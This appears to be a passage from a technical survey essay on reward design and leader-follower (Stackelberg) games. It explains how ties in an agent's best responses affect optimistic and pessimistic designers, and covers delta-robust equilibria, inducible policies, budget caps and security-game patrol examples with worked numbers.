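The argument also depends on there being finitely many policies. Suppose an agent can run a machine at any speed y from 0 to 1, or take a shortcut that is useless to the designer. The designer chooses a number x from 0 to 1. Running at speed y then earns the agent a reward of 1 − (y − x)², and the shortcut earns it x. The agent's best speed is x, which earns it 1. This beats the shortcut when x is below 1 and ties with it when x = 1. If the designer's payoff is the machine's speed, or 0 for the shortcut, the designer is guaranteed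 x when x is below 1, but only 0 when x = 1. So no choice of x is best, even though the reward is not subtracted from the designer's payoff.

A best reward also exists if the designer is limited to finitely many rewards, because a finite list of values always has a largest value. If bonuses come in steps of h, and one of the steps falls exactly on 1, the best bonus is 1 + h and the designer gets 9 − h. Finer steps bring the payoff closer to 9, but they also bring the bonus closer to 1, where the designer is guaranteed only 0.

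Rewards stored in a computer already lie on such a grid, but it may be too fine to help. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, the smallest number above 1 is about 1.00000012, which would be the best bonus if sums were exact. But if the agent's program adds it to the reward of 2 for G in the same format, the sum rounds to exactly 3, and the tie returns.

### Living without a best reward

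The simplest response is to accept the supremum as the value of the problem and choose a reward that comes close to it, such as a bonus of 1.01 in the running example. Sinha accordingly defines the optimistic value as a maximum over the leader's choices and the pessimistic value as a supremum. The designer loses very little, provided the agent responds to such small differences. Requiring the wanted policy to lead by a fixed margin deals with both the lack of a best reward and the agent's possible failure to respond to small differences.

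A different approximation relaxes the agent's side of the problem. Assume that the agent may choose any policy that earns it within d of the maximum, and guard against the worst of those. In Salas's example of this approach, the set of acceptable replies changes gradually instead of suddenly. The same happens in the running example if the agent can randomise. With a bonus of 1 + z, playing G with probability p earns the agent 3 + pz, which is z(1 − p) below the maximum. If z is greater than d, the agent may therefore play G with any probability from 1 − d/z upwards, and in the worst case the designer gets

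(9 − z)(1 − d/z)

The guarantee is largest when z is 3√d, so a best bonus now exists. If d is 0.01, the best bonus is 1.3 and guarantees 8.41. If d is 0.0001, it is 1.03 and guarantees about 8.94. As d shrinks to zero, the guarantee approaches 9, which agrees with Caruso and colleagues' convergence result for approximations of this kind. The best bonus also approaches 1, so the designer has to choose a tolerance and keep to it.

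Leaders who find both extremes implausible can weight the tied replies by probability, as in the intermediate problem of the first section. *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri, 2026) uses an example from Mallozzi and Morgan that shows how the weights affect the leader's choice. In a slightly simplified form, the leader chooses a scale a between 0 and 1, and the follower is then indifferent between two replies, one of which gives the leader a + a² and the other a − a². An optimist chooses a = 1, hoping for 2, while a pessimist chooses a = 1/2, which guarantees 1/4.

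If the bad reply has probability 7/8, the leader's average payoff is a − ¾a², which is highest at a = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. If the bad reply has probability 3/4 or less, the leader does best to choose a = 1, as an optimist would, although the bad reply would then leave it with nothing. The probabilities matter a great deal here because the follower is indifferent at every scale and the leader cannot nudge it toward the good reply. A leader who maximizes the average also gives up the pessimist's guarantee of 1/4, since the bad reply brings only 2/9 at a = 2/3.

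With intermediate weights, a best reward may still not exist. Caruso and colleagues note that the intermediate problem has all the difficulties of the pessimistic one. In the running example, no bonus is best unless the agent is certain to play G at the tie.

A designer can also ask which outcomes are consistent with both players acting optimally, rather than look for one recommended reward. Caruso and colleagues answered this for games with one follower in *Lower Stackelberg equilibria*. They assume that the payoffs are continuous and that the follower's set of options is closed, bounded and varies continuously with the leader's choice. An outcome is then subgame perfect if and only if the follower's reply is a best response and the leader's payoff lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values of the game.

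The leader gets at least the pessimistic value in such an equilibrium. If it were getting less, it could switch to a choice that secures more even when the follower picks the best response that is worst for the leader. Any payoff at or above the pessimistic value is possible, because the follower can plan to give the agreed reply to the leader's equilibrium choice and the worst best response to any other choice. The leader then cannot gain by switching, and the follower loses nothing by following the plan, since every reply in it is a best response.

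The 2026 paper extends the result to several followers, who observe the leader and then play a game among themselves. A best response is now an equilibrium of the followers' game, and there may be more than one. In one of the paper's examples, the leader chooses P or Q and two followers then settle on one of two equilibria:

| Leader's choice | Leader's payoff in one equilibrium | Leader's payoff in the other |
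|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 1 |

An optimistic leader chooses Q expecting 3, and a pessimistic leader chooses Q because it guarantees at least 1. But P with a payoff of 2 is also a subgame-perfect outcome. It arises if the followers would answer Q with the equilibrium that gives the leader 1, which makes P the better choice. Only P with a payoff of 0 is impossible, because the leader can always get at least 1 by choosing Q.

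Unlike a pessimistic optimum, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists under the standard assumptions of continuous payoffs and closed, bounded ranges of choice, plus some conditions on the followers' options and preferences. Caruso and colleagues prove this by starting from the best outcome for the leader when the followers respond optimally. In the running example, the optimistic and pessimistic values are both 9, but the only outcome that reaches 9 is a bonus of 1 with the agent playing G, and setting that bonus guarantees the designer only 0.

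## The case for making the agent strictly prefer the wanted policy

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about a bonus of exactly 1, but at 1.01 the designer gets 8.99 under both assumptions. On a third view, the designer should therefore choose a reward with no harmful ties, so that nobody has to predict how the agent would break them. How far above 1 the bonus should be depends on how close the agent comes to maximising its reward.

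### Two uses of a small number

Theorists add a small number to this problem in two similar-looking ways that have different meanings. In the first, the number ε is the loss that the designer will accept. A bonus of 1 + ε guarantees the designer 9 − ε, which is within ε of the supremum, so the bonus is called ε-optimal. The agent still maximises its reward perfectly, so the designer can make ε as small as it likes.

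The other number, δ, describes the agent, like the tolerance d in the previous section. The agent may pick any response whose reward is less than δ below the best it could get, and the designer guards against the response that is worst for the designer. When the bonus x is above 1, B gives the agent x − 1 less reward than G. An agent that picks one policy outright may therefore play B at any bonus below 1 + δ. The best bonus is 1 + δ, which guarantees the designer 9 − δ.

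The formulas match, but the designer cannot choose δ freely. Suppose the designer offers a bonus of 1.01 because it is willing to lose 0.01, but the agent ignores any difference smaller than 0.05. The agent may then play B, and the designer gets 0. A bonus of 1.05 would have guaranteed 8.95. Overestimating the agent's tolerance does much less harm in this example, since a designer who allows for 0.1 still gets 8.9.

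The guarantee of 9 − δ also depends on the agent not randomising. With a bonus of 1.01, an agent that plays B 99% of the time loses 0.0099 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.01, and the designer gets only about 0.09. Against such an agent, the best bonus is the 1.3 from the previous section, which guarantees 8.41. Randomisation doesn't matter in this way when the agent maximises exactly, because every policy in an optimal mixture is itself optimal. An agent with some tolerance can include a policy that earns over δ less than the best policy, as long as it plays that policy rarely enough.

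### The delta-robust Stackelberg equilibrium

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, turned the agent's tolerance into a solution concept. For any δ above 0, they replace the best-response set with a larger one:

BR_δ(x) = all y for which R(x, y) > (max over w of R(x, w)) − δ

A δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium pairs a commitment x\* with a reply y\*. The commitment maximises

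min over y in BR_δ(x) of U(x, y)

and y\* is the reply in BR_δ(x\*) that is worst for the leader. The leader may randomise, while the follower picks one action from a finite list.

The follower may fall short of its maximum because the leader misjudged its payoffs, or because the follower misread the leader's strategy or failed to find its best reply. The leader doesn't need to know which. Suppose the designer's estimate of the reward from each policy is wrong by at most 0.002. In the designer's calculation, the agent's true best policy then earns at most 0.004 less than the top policy, since the designer may have underestimated one and overestimated the other. A δ of 0.005 covers this error. In the earlier example, a bonus of 1.001 failed because B earned the agent 3.002 instead of 3. A bonus of 1.005 would have worked, because the agent would have earned 3.005 from G.

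Another approach models the follower's mistakes as random, with better replies more likely than worse ones. Gan and colleagues instead guard against the worst case because that requires knowing less about the follower.

Making the agent strictly prefer one policy can give the designer a lower worst-case payoff than guarding against every nearly optimal reply. For any amount c below δ, Gan and colleagues construct games in which every δ-robust commitment leaves the follower several nearly optimal replies, and the leader's payoffs from the best and worst of them differ by at least c. The leader in these games could make any single reply better for the follower than all others by more than δ, but its worst-case payoff is higher when it tolerates several.

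### Why the inequality must be strict

At a bonus of 1 + δ, B earns the agent exactly δ less than the wanted policy. The strict inequality excludes B, so the designer can offer this bonus and get 9 − δ. If the definition used ≥, B would still be a permitted response at 1 + δ. The designer would have to offer slightly more, and because a smaller excess would always be better, no bonus would be optimal. This is the same problem that occurred at a bonus of 1, now at 1 + δ.

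Gan and colleagues show the same problem in a game with three actions for the leader. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell, and δ is between 0 and 1:

| Leader's action | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, −δ | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only when it plays Middle and the follower plays Right, so it wants to play Middle as often as possible while still keeping the follower from choosing Left. If the leader always plays Middle, the follower loses exactly δ by choosing Left. Under the ≥ version, the follower may still choose Left, so the leader's guaranteed payoff is 0.

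The leader can rule out Left by playing Top with a small probability ξ. Left then costs the follower

ξ + (1 − ξ)δ = δ + ξ(1 − δ)

which is more than δ. The leader's guarantee is 1 − ξ, so it wants ξ to be as small as possible, but at ξ = 0 the guarantee drops to 0. No commitment is best. With the strict inequality, the leader can simply play Middle every time, which rules out Left and earns it 1.

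The leader has no reason to play Bottom. But Left is the follower's best reply to Bottom, which rules out the objection that the follower would never have reason to play Left.

An earlier method by Pita, Jain and colleagues used non-strict inequalities both for replies the follower might choose and for replies it would reject, so a reply with a loss of exactly δ, the limit of the follower's tolerance, could count as either. Gan and colleagues object that such a follower breaks ties against the leader within its tolerance but in the leader's favour at the limit. Their own definition also favours the leader at that limit, since it assumes that the follower rejects a loss of exactly δ. This matters less than the original tie, because a cautious leader can set δ slightly above the largest loss it expects the follower to accept.

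### Why a best commitment exists

The existence proof in the previous section failed because the agent could choose B at a bonus of 1 but not at any bonus just above it. The strict tolerance prevents this. Suppose the agent's loss from reply y at commitment x is δ − s, where s > 0. A small enough change in x changes this loss by less than s, so y remains within the tolerance. Since the agent has finitely many replies, one neighbourhood of x works for all those permitted at x, so they all remain permitted throughout it.

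With continuous payoffs and a closed and bounded range of commitments, the earlier proof now works. Suppose a sequence of commitments approaches some commitment x\* while the leader's guarantees approach the supremum. The worst reply for the leader permitted at x\* is also permitted at the later commitments in the sequence, so each of their guarantees is at most what the leader gets from that reply. In the limit, the guarantee at x\* equals the supremum. With ≥, the proof fails because a reply may fall exactly δ short of the follower's best payoff at x\* but more than δ short at every commitment in the sequence.

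Gan and colleagues prove existence differently, using a method that also computes the equilibrium. They divide the leader's commitments into regions according to which replies the follower may choose, which of these is best for the follower and which is worst for the leader. They then solve a linear program in each region, loosening the strict inequalities to ≥ so that a solution exists. The best solution may lie at an edge where some reply gives the follower exactly δ less than its best reply and so should not count. Removing that reply cannot make the leader's worst case worse, so the commitment gives the leader at least the value the program computed. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of replies.

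In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the strict definition to contracts and note that the same argument guarantees that a best robust contract exists. In the contract example from the second section, a payment of 3.03 makes hard work better for the agent than ordinary work by exactly 0.01, which is just enough to rule out ordinary work when δ is 0.01.

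### Earlier ways of smoothing the pessimistic problem

Researchers in bilevel optimisation had already used small tolerances to deal with missing optima. Caruso and colleagues credit Loridan and Morgan with the strict version, and give an example in which the non-strict one fails. The leader chooses x between 0 and 1, and the follower then chooses y in the same range at a cost of

−y² + (1 + x)y − x

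This cost is −x at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, with a hump in between, so the follower loses x by choosing 1 instead of 0. If it accepts losses up to and including ε, where ε is below 1/4, it may choose y = 1 when x equals ε. When x exceeds ε, it may not choose 1 or anything near it. The set of permitted replies therefore has an isolated extra member, y = 1, at x = ε, just as the best-response set had B at a bonus of 1. The strict inequality, which allows only losses below ε, removes that member.

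The hump matters here. Caruso and colleagues show that the non-strict version also works if the follower's cost has a suitable single-valley shape, because the permitted replies then shrink gradually instead of disappearing all at once. This is why a non-strict tolerance worked in the previous section, where the agent could randomise between G and B in any proportion. An agent that must choose G or B outright has no intermediate options, so the strict inequality is necessary.

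Loridan and Morgan's approach approximates the original pessimistic problem by shrinking the tolerance towards zero. Caruso and colleagues call the limit of the resulting solutions a viscosity solution and offer it as a substitute for the missing optimum. This limit can be a poor choice in practice. In one of their examples (omitting a constraint that doesn't affect the answer), the leader chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise x + y, and the follower chooses y between −1 and 1 to minimise xy. If x is above 0, an exact follower chooses −1, so the leader gets x − 1 and wants x to be small. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent and may choose 1, which gives the leader 1.

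With a tolerance of ε, the leader's best choice is √ε, and its worst-case cost is −1 + 2√ε. For ε = 0.01, it chooses 0.1 and its cost is at most −0.8. For ε = 0.0001, it chooses 0.01 and its cost is at most −0.98. As ε shrinks, the choices approach 0, which is the viscosity solution, but a leader who chooses exactly 0 may have a cost of 1.

Bergounioux and Haddou (2018), in *A regularization method for ill-posed bilevel optimization problems*, change the follower's objective instead of its tolerance. They assume that the leader's payoff is positive and give the follower a small additional cost proportional to the square of that payoff. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

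R(x, y) − εU(x, y)²

The agent cares mostly about its own reward but slightly prefers outcomes that are worse for the designer, so among policies with the same reward, it chooses the one the designer likes least. Under convexity assumptions, all the agent's best responses then give the designer the same payoff. This payoff varies continuously with the designer's choice, so a best choice exists. In the optimistic version, the agent instead slightly prefers outcomes that are better for the designer.

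If the agent can randomise in the running example, the best bonus under this method is about 1.156 when ε is 0.001, and the designer gets about 8.84. When ε is 0.0001, the best bonus is about 1.016 and the designer gets about 8.98. In both cases the agent plays G with probability 1, because the bonus is just large enough to overcome its slight preference against the designer.

As ε shrinks, the best bonus approaches 1, which is not a solution to the pessimistic problem. Bergounioux and Haddou prove that the limit is a solution only under an extra condition, roughly that the slope of the follower's cost does not shrink to zero. In the running example, the slope is the bonus minus 1, which does shrink to zero.

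These methods use the small number as a mathematical device that should eventually disappear, whereas Gan and colleagues keep it fixed as a property of the follower.

### Near-optimal policies in a Markov decision process

An agent in a finite Markov decision process has finitely many deterministic policies, so a strict tolerance works there too. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) used one in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, before Gan and colleagues published their general analysis. Their designer tries to change an existing reward function as little as possible, but every deterministic policy that is nearly optimal under the new rewards must be acceptable. The designer also wants the worst of these policies to perform well under the original rewards. A best reward function exists whenever at least one policy is acceptable.

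This requirement is more flexible than asking for one strictly preferred policy. If the designer only wants a robot to stay out of a certain room, the robot may take any of several routes around it.

When the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next, Banihashem and colleagues give an explicit formula for the rewards that make one acceptable policy win by the required amount. If the agent makes a single choice between G, worth 2 to it, and B, worth 3, and the tolerance is 0.01, the formula raises G to 2.505 and lowers B to 2.495. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the rewards, which is about 0.71 here, compared with 1.01 for raising G alone.

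The required gap is larger in states that the agent rarely visits. A state that accounts for a tenth of the agent's discounted time contributes a tenth of its reward gap to the agent's overall score, so the gap there must be 0.1 to give the wanted policy a lead of 0.01.

### Regions of rewards and their interiors

Wu and colleagues take a geometric approach to the same problem. Their designer places bonuses on certain states, so each possible allocation is a point x with one coordinate for each of those states. For every occupancy measure m (the discounted count of the agent's actions in each state), they define a region:

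region of m = all x for which m belongs to BR(x)

Because the agent's total reward is linear in the bonuses, each region is a convex set with flat sides. In the running example, the space of rewards is a line. The region of B contains all bonuses up to 1, the region of G contains all bonuses from 1 up, and the region of any mixture contains only 1. A harmful tie occurs where the regions of G and B meet.

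The designer should therefore find a region whose behaviour gives it the best optimistic value, and choose a point in the interior. A point x is in the interior if some positive c satisfies

x + cv is in the region for every v whose coordinates have absolute values adding up to at most 1

Wu and colleagues define the margin of a set of bonuses x as the largest c for which the agent's behaviour stays optimal whenever the bonuses change by a total of at most c. The bonuses that make a given behaviour optimal form a convex region, so it is enough to check the cases where one bonus rises or falls by c and the others stay fixed.

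In the grid example from the first section, the route through the bonus square is optimal for the agent if the bonus is at least 1. With a budget of exactly 1, the designer can only make that route tie with another. With a budget of 1.5, the designer can spend it all and make the agent prefer the route by a margin of 0.5. Whether the designer can make the agent strictly prefer the wanted policy depends on the budget and on where the designer may place bonuses.

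This margin is a distance in the space of rewards, while δ is an amount of the agent's total reward. The two are equal in the running example because the agent receives the whole bonus whenever it plays G. They would differ if the wanted policy reached the bonus state only half the time and the alternative never reached it. A bonus 0.2 above the level that creates a tie would then give a margin of 0.2, but the wanted policy would lead by only 0.1 in expected reward.

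When the designer pays for the bonus, requiring the agent to prefer the wanted policy by a margin of at least c restores a best reward, with a bonus of 1 + c. Choosing an interior point doesn't restore one by itself.

Wu and colleagues prove that the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal at an interior point of such a region. The proof applies to a designer that earns 1 whenever the agent acts in a state where bonuses are allowed, and 0 elsewhere. A network defender who wants to lure an attacker to decoys has this kind of payoff.

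If the result were false, the agent would be indifferent at x between the wanted behaviour and another that visits the bonus states less often. For example, the wanted behaviour might have 1 discounted visit and the alternative 0.4. If the designer then lowered every bonus by 0.1, the wanted behaviour would lose 0.1 of reward and the alternative only 0.04, so the agent would prefer the alternative by 0.06. Any such reduction, however small, would stop the wanted behaviour from being optimal, so x could not be in the interior of the region where that behaviour is optimal.

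Some ties can remain at an interior point. For example, two routes may pass through the same bonus square and always earn the agent the same reward. This tie is harmless because the designer also values the two routes equally.

The proof needs the designer's payoff to match the places where the designer can put bonuses. Wu and colleagues give another grid example in which the designer wants the agent to pass through one square but can place a bonus only on a different square. Two routes lead to the bonus, and only one passes through the square the designer wants. A bonus of 0.5 is in the interior of both routes' regions, since both routes remain optimal if the bonus changes slightly. But the agent is indifferent between them, so the designer gets 1 if the agent takes the route through the wanted square and 0 if it takes the other.

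For designers with other payoffs, Wu and colleagues therefore use regions in the space of all possible rewards, which has a separate coordinate for every action in every state. An interior point of one of these regions has exactly one optimal occupancy measure. This is because any other behaviour must differ from the wanted one in how often the agent takes some action in some state, say by d. Changing the reward for that action in that state by c, in the right direction, gives the other behaviour a gain of cd relative to the wanted one. If the wanted behaviour is still optimal after that change, it must have been ahead by at least cd before it.

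The designer may be unable to reach such a point because it can change only some of these rewards. In the grid with two routes to the bonus, changing the bonus changes the agent's reward from both routes equally, so the tie remains.

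## Whether the designer can always break a tie

The designer may be unable to break a tie in favour of the policy it wants, because the small changes open to it may all favour a different one. The main argument for assuming a favourable choice is that the designer can nudge the agent towards the wanted policy. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) contains a strong version of this argument, in which an arbitrarily small change in the leader's strategy can always make the follower strictly prefer one of its best responses, so the leader loses essentially nothing by assuming the favourable one. But the response the follower then prefers may not be the one the leader needs.

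In the proof of the generic-value theorem, the leader moves slightly towards another commitment, at which the follower strictly prefers the wanted reply. The nudge works only if such a commitment exists. In reward design, a policy is inducible if some permitted reward makes it strictly best for the agent. The designer can test this by working out how far ahead of its rivals the policy can get:

largest lead of G = max over permitted x of [R(x, G) − the most that any other deterministic policy earns at x]

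G is inducible if its largest lead is above 0. In the running example, B is the only rival and the lead is x − 1, so G is inducible if the designer may offer a bonus above 1.

Theorists often assume that ties can be broken or do not arise. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023), which studies a leader learning how to commit, assumes that the follower reply the leader wants is a best response throughout a small ball of commitments. According to *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier work on incentives in Markov decision processes assumed that the agent has a unique best policy, although it may have several.

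### A cap of exactly 1

Suppose that the designer in the running example cannot offer a bonus above 1. At a bonus of 1, the designer gets 9 or 0, depending on the agent. The only nudge available is downwards, and it makes the agent strictly prefer B. The outcome is very sensitive to the cap:

| Largest bonus allowed | Highest optimistic value | Highest pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
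| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 9 | 9 (approached, not reached) |

In the four-by-four grid of Wu and colleagues, a budget of exactly 1 is also enough to create the tie but not to break it.

The same problem can arise in contracts. In *Budget-Feasible Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025) study a principal with a limited budget who pays agents only if a project succeeds. Suppose there is one agent, whose effort costs 1/2, and the project brings in 1 if the agent works and nothing otherwise. A principal with a budget of 1/2 can offer at most 1/2, which just covers the effort. The agent is then indifferent, and the principal gets 1/2 if the agent works and 0 otherwise.

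Wu and colleagues worked out when a limited budget causes this problem. As in the previous section, the designer earns 1 only when the agent acts in a state where bonuses are allowed. Let C be the budget and v the highest value an optimistic designer could reach within it. They prove that some allocation of bonuses guarantees v, however the agent breaks ties, if and only if that designer could reach v without spending all of C.

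To see why spare budget is enough, take an allocation that reaches v with something left over, and add a small amount e to the bonus in every permitted state. A policy m then earns the agent an extra e for each (discounted) visit to those states. The designer's payoff U(m) counts the same visits, so the agent's new reward is

old reward of m + e × U(m)

The agent's reward now includes a small multiple, e, of the designer's payoff. If two tied policies make 0.9 and 0.4 visits, an e of 0.01 puts the better one ahead by 0.005. Policies that were already behind stay behind if e is small enough, and any remaining ties are between policies the designer values equally.

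For the other direction, suppose an allocation guarantees v but spends the whole budget C. Every policy tied under it must then give the designer v. Now suppose the designer cuts one bonus very slightly. Of the tied policies, the one that visits that state least loses least, so it is still optimal for the agent and still gives the designer v, for less than C. So if v requires the whole budget, no allocation can guarantee it.

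Only the step that spreads the spare budget depends on the special form of the designer's payoff. For other payoffs, Wu and colleagues leave open which condition is both necessary and sufficient for their kind of robust solution to exist.

Under their assumptions, few budgets cause the problem. The agent has finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer has finitely many possible best payoffs, and each has a smallest budget that makes it reachable. The problem arises only if C equals one of these thresholds. But a designer who uses an optimistic model to find the smallest sufficient budget will get a threshold. Guo and colleagues raise a similar concern about security agencies, which may buy too few patrols, or the wrong kind, if they rely on optimistic forecasts.

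### Policies that earn the same under every reward

Extra budget cannot break a tie between two policies that earn the agent the same amount whatever the designer does. Wu and colleagues show this by removing an obstacle from their grid, which gives the agent four routes instead of two. Two pass through the bonus square and earn 2 + x, while the other two lead to the other goal and earn 3. One pair or the other is always optimal, so the agent never has a unique best response.

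These ties don't harm the designer, because it values the two routes in each pair equally. With a budget above 1, the designer can make both good routes better for the agent than both bad ones, so it doesn't need the agent to have a unique best response.

The tie does matter in the grid from the end of the previous section, where both routes lead to the bonus but only one passes through the square the designer cares about. This tie is unbreakable, meaning that no reward the designer can set removes it, even with a budget of 1,000. The assumption in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* would not exclude this case by itself, because the wanted route is a best response throughout a range of bonuses, as is the unwanted one.

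A short formula separates the two cases. For policies m and m′, the difference in the agent's reward is

R(x, m) − R(x, m′) = difference without bonuses + sum over i of xᵢ × (visits to state i under m − visits under m′)

where i runs over the states in which the designer may place a bonus. If the policies earn the same without bonuses and visit all of these states equally often, the difference is 0 for every x and the tie is unbreakable. It is harmless if the designer's payoff depends only on the same visits, as in the grid with four routes. It can be harmful if the payoff depends on anything else.

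The designer may also be able to break a tie only in favour of the unwanted policy. Suppose two policies earn the same without bonuses, and the designer can add a bonus in only one state, which the unwanted policy visits twice as often as the wanted one. Any positive bonus then favours the unwanted policy. If the designer cannot impose penalties, the wanted policy is a best response only when the bonus is zero, and the unwanted policy is then a best response too.

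### Patrols that follow fixed routes

Security games provide the most detailed evidence. A defender commits to a random plan for patrolling several targets, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks one target to attack. Researchers usually assume that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and Guo and colleagues note that real systems also use this assumption, including one at Los Angeles International Airport and one for the US Federal Air Marshal Service. The standard justification is the nudge, in which the defender guards the target it would rather see attacked very slightly less, so that the attacker strictly prefers it.

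This may be impossible if one patrol covers several targets together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a single patrol can either follow a route past targets 1, 2 and 3 or guard target 4. The payoffs are:

| Target | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Defender, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
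| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

Let p be the probability that the patrol follows the route. Attacking target 1 earns the attacker 1 − 2p on average, target 2 earns twice as much, and target 3 earns three times as much. Target 3 is better than target 2 when 1 − 2p is positive, and target 1 is better than target 2 when it is negative, because the attacker loses less there. Target 2 is a best response only when p = 0.5, where all three targets earn 0.

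| p | Attacker's best targets | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 50 or 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 8.55 |

An optimistic defender chooses p = 0.5 and expects a payoff of 50. Moving p slightly in either direction yields a payoff of about 0, so a small change cannot secure the 50 here. The defender does much better than 0 by following the route more often, which leaves target 4 exposed enough to attract the attacker. The attacker switches to target 4 when p passes 9/14 (about 0.643), and just above that point the defender gets almost 8.79.

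Guo and colleagues build on this idea by defining the utility guarantee of a commitment as the best payoff the defender can secure by playing something arbitrarily close to it, if the attacker breaks any remaining ties against the defender. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment with the highest guarantee. In the example it is p = 9/14, with a guarantee of 8.79, while p = 0.5 has a guarantee of 0. One always exists, and its guarantee equals the supremum of the pessimistic values. The defender still has to play slightly to one side of it, just as a designer in the running example has to offer slightly more than 1.

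In tests by Guo and colleagues, finding this equilibrium took almost the same time as computing the optimistic solution. For each target, a linear program computes the largest lead the defender can give it, meaning how much more the attacker earns from it than from any other target. In the example, these leads are 0.25 for target 1, 0 for target 2, 1 for target 3 and 5 for target 4. The defender then solves the usual optimistic problem but does not count on the attacker choosing target 2, because its lead is 0. If several targets always earn the attacker the same amount, the defender treats them as a group and assumes that the attacker picks the one that is worst for the defender.

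The loss from trusting the optimistic forecast varies from game to game. In another of their examples, with four targets and four possible routes, the forecast for the optimistic commitment is −1/3. Staying close to that commitment brings at best −2/3, while a different one brings almost −1/2. They also describe a family of games in which the optimistic commitment guarantees only 1/(n − 1), where n grows with the size of the game, while another commitment guarantees 1/2.

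Guo and colleagues also generated 500 random games, 50 in each of ten settings, with 400 to 800 targets and 3 or 5 patrols. Depending on the setting, the optimistic forecast exceeded the guarantee in 18 to 38% of games, and a different commitment had a higher guarantee in 4 to 14%. In total, the forecast was too high in 127 games, and a different commitment guaranteed more in 38 of those. In the other 89, the optimist would have picked a good patrol plan but expected too much from it.

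These percentages probably overstate how often the problem would arise with finely measured payoffs. Guo and colleagues drew each payoff from six whole numbers, so the attacker's two payoffs for a target had only 36 possible combinations. With hundreds of targets in each game, exact coincidences were bound to be common. If both of the attacker's payoffs for one target shift by the same amount, the target's largest lead shifts by that amount too, so only one shift makes the lead exactly 0. If payoffs came from a continuous distribution, the probability that a target could tie for best but never win outright would therefore be zero.

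The four-target example shows how much a small payoff change near such a coincidence can matter. If the attacker's payoff from target 2 when unguarded is 2.01 instead of 2, target 2 becomes inducible and the defender can secure about 50. If it is 1.99, target 2 is never a best response and even an optimist expects only 8.79. The optimist and the pessimist agree in both cases, which is consistent with the generic-value theorem. But a defender who cannot measure the attacker's payoffs to within 0.01 cannot tell which of these games it is playing.

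### When the leader wants a random reply

A different failure occurs when the leader wants the follower to randomise. Sinha studies games in which chance affects the payoffs after both players have chosen, and both players dislike risk. An optimistic equilibrium always exists in these games, but the follower's part in it is not always inducible. Sinha allows random replies, so he uses a broader definition that also counts a reply as inducible if unique best responses to nearby commitments come arbitrarily close to it.

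His example from the third section, in which the leader wants an even mixture of actions a and b, shows how this happens. At the tie, a gives the follower a reward of 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, while b gives 3/8 for certain. The follower values a gamble at its mean minus its average shortfall below the mean, which for a is 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, so it is indifferent between a, b and every mixture of them. Whenever the follower has a unique best response, it is a or b for certain, which is not close to the even mixture.

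The leader's dislike of risk is essential here. A leader who cared only about its average payoff would do at least as well with one of the two actions as with a mixture, so it would not need a random reply.

Sinha proves that the follower has a unique best response to every commitment if two conditions hold. First, the follower's attitude to risk must lead it to value a blend of two gambles more than the average of their separate values, unless the gambles differ only by a fixed sum. Two gambles that differ in any other way then can't both be optimal, because a blend would be better. Second, roughly, no two different mixtures of optimal actions can pay the follower the same in every outcome, because it would value them equally whatever its attitude to risk. When both conditions hold, the follower's response also changes continuously with the commitment, the optimistic and pessimistic values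 are equal, and a best commitment exists.

Entropic utility, a standard measure of risk aversion based on exponentials, satisfies the condition on risk. The measure in the first example does not, and neither does conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes. But entropic utility alone does not guarantee that the leader can break a tie. In a second example, every reply at the tie gives the follower exactly 1/2 in every outcome, and the leader again wants an even mixture that it cannot induce.

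Reward designers have the same difficulty if they want the agent to randomize. In the running example, an agent that plays G half the time earns the average of 2 + x and 3, which is never more than the larger of the two, so no bonus can make that policy strictly best. This problem doesn't arise for the language model in the first section, because its penalty for drifting makes a random policy the unique best one.

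### What it takes to remove the obstacles

The optimist can reply that most of these examples depend on tight limits on what the designer may do. A designer with more money or finer control could break the ties.

A larger bonus breaks the tie in the running example, but only if the designer can relax the limit. A school or a security agency might be able to increase its budget slightly, but a cap that guards against reward hacking, like the one Wang and colleagues use, is harder to raise. The extra bonus must also benefit the wanted policy more than its rivals, which it does not do when both routes end at the same bonus square.

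Breaking that tie requires a reward on another feature of the agent's behaviour. A bonus of 0.01 on the square the designer cares about would put the wanted route ahead by 0.01, but the designer would have to be able to detect whether the agent passed through that square and reward that separately.

The corresponding remedy in security games is a more flexible patrol. Suppose the patrol in the four-target example can skip target 2 on one trip in a hundred. When p is 0.5, it guards target 2 with probability 0.495, so attacking target 2 earns the attacker 0.02 and attacking target 1 or 3 still earns 0. The attacker strictly prefers target 2, and the defender gets 49.5. Guo and colleagues prove that if patrols can skip any of the targets on their routes, every optimistic equilibrium is also an inducible one, as long as the defender sometimes guards the attacked target. But they point out that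 air marshals assigned to a series of connecting flights cannot skip one in the middle.

A designer who could reward every action in every state separately, by any amount, could make any deterministic policy strictly best, apart from harmless differences in states the agent never reaches. A large bonus for each action the policy prescribes would be enough. But the designer would need to know the right action in every state and recognise it when the agent takes it. In many applications, designers set a reward because they lack this knowledge.

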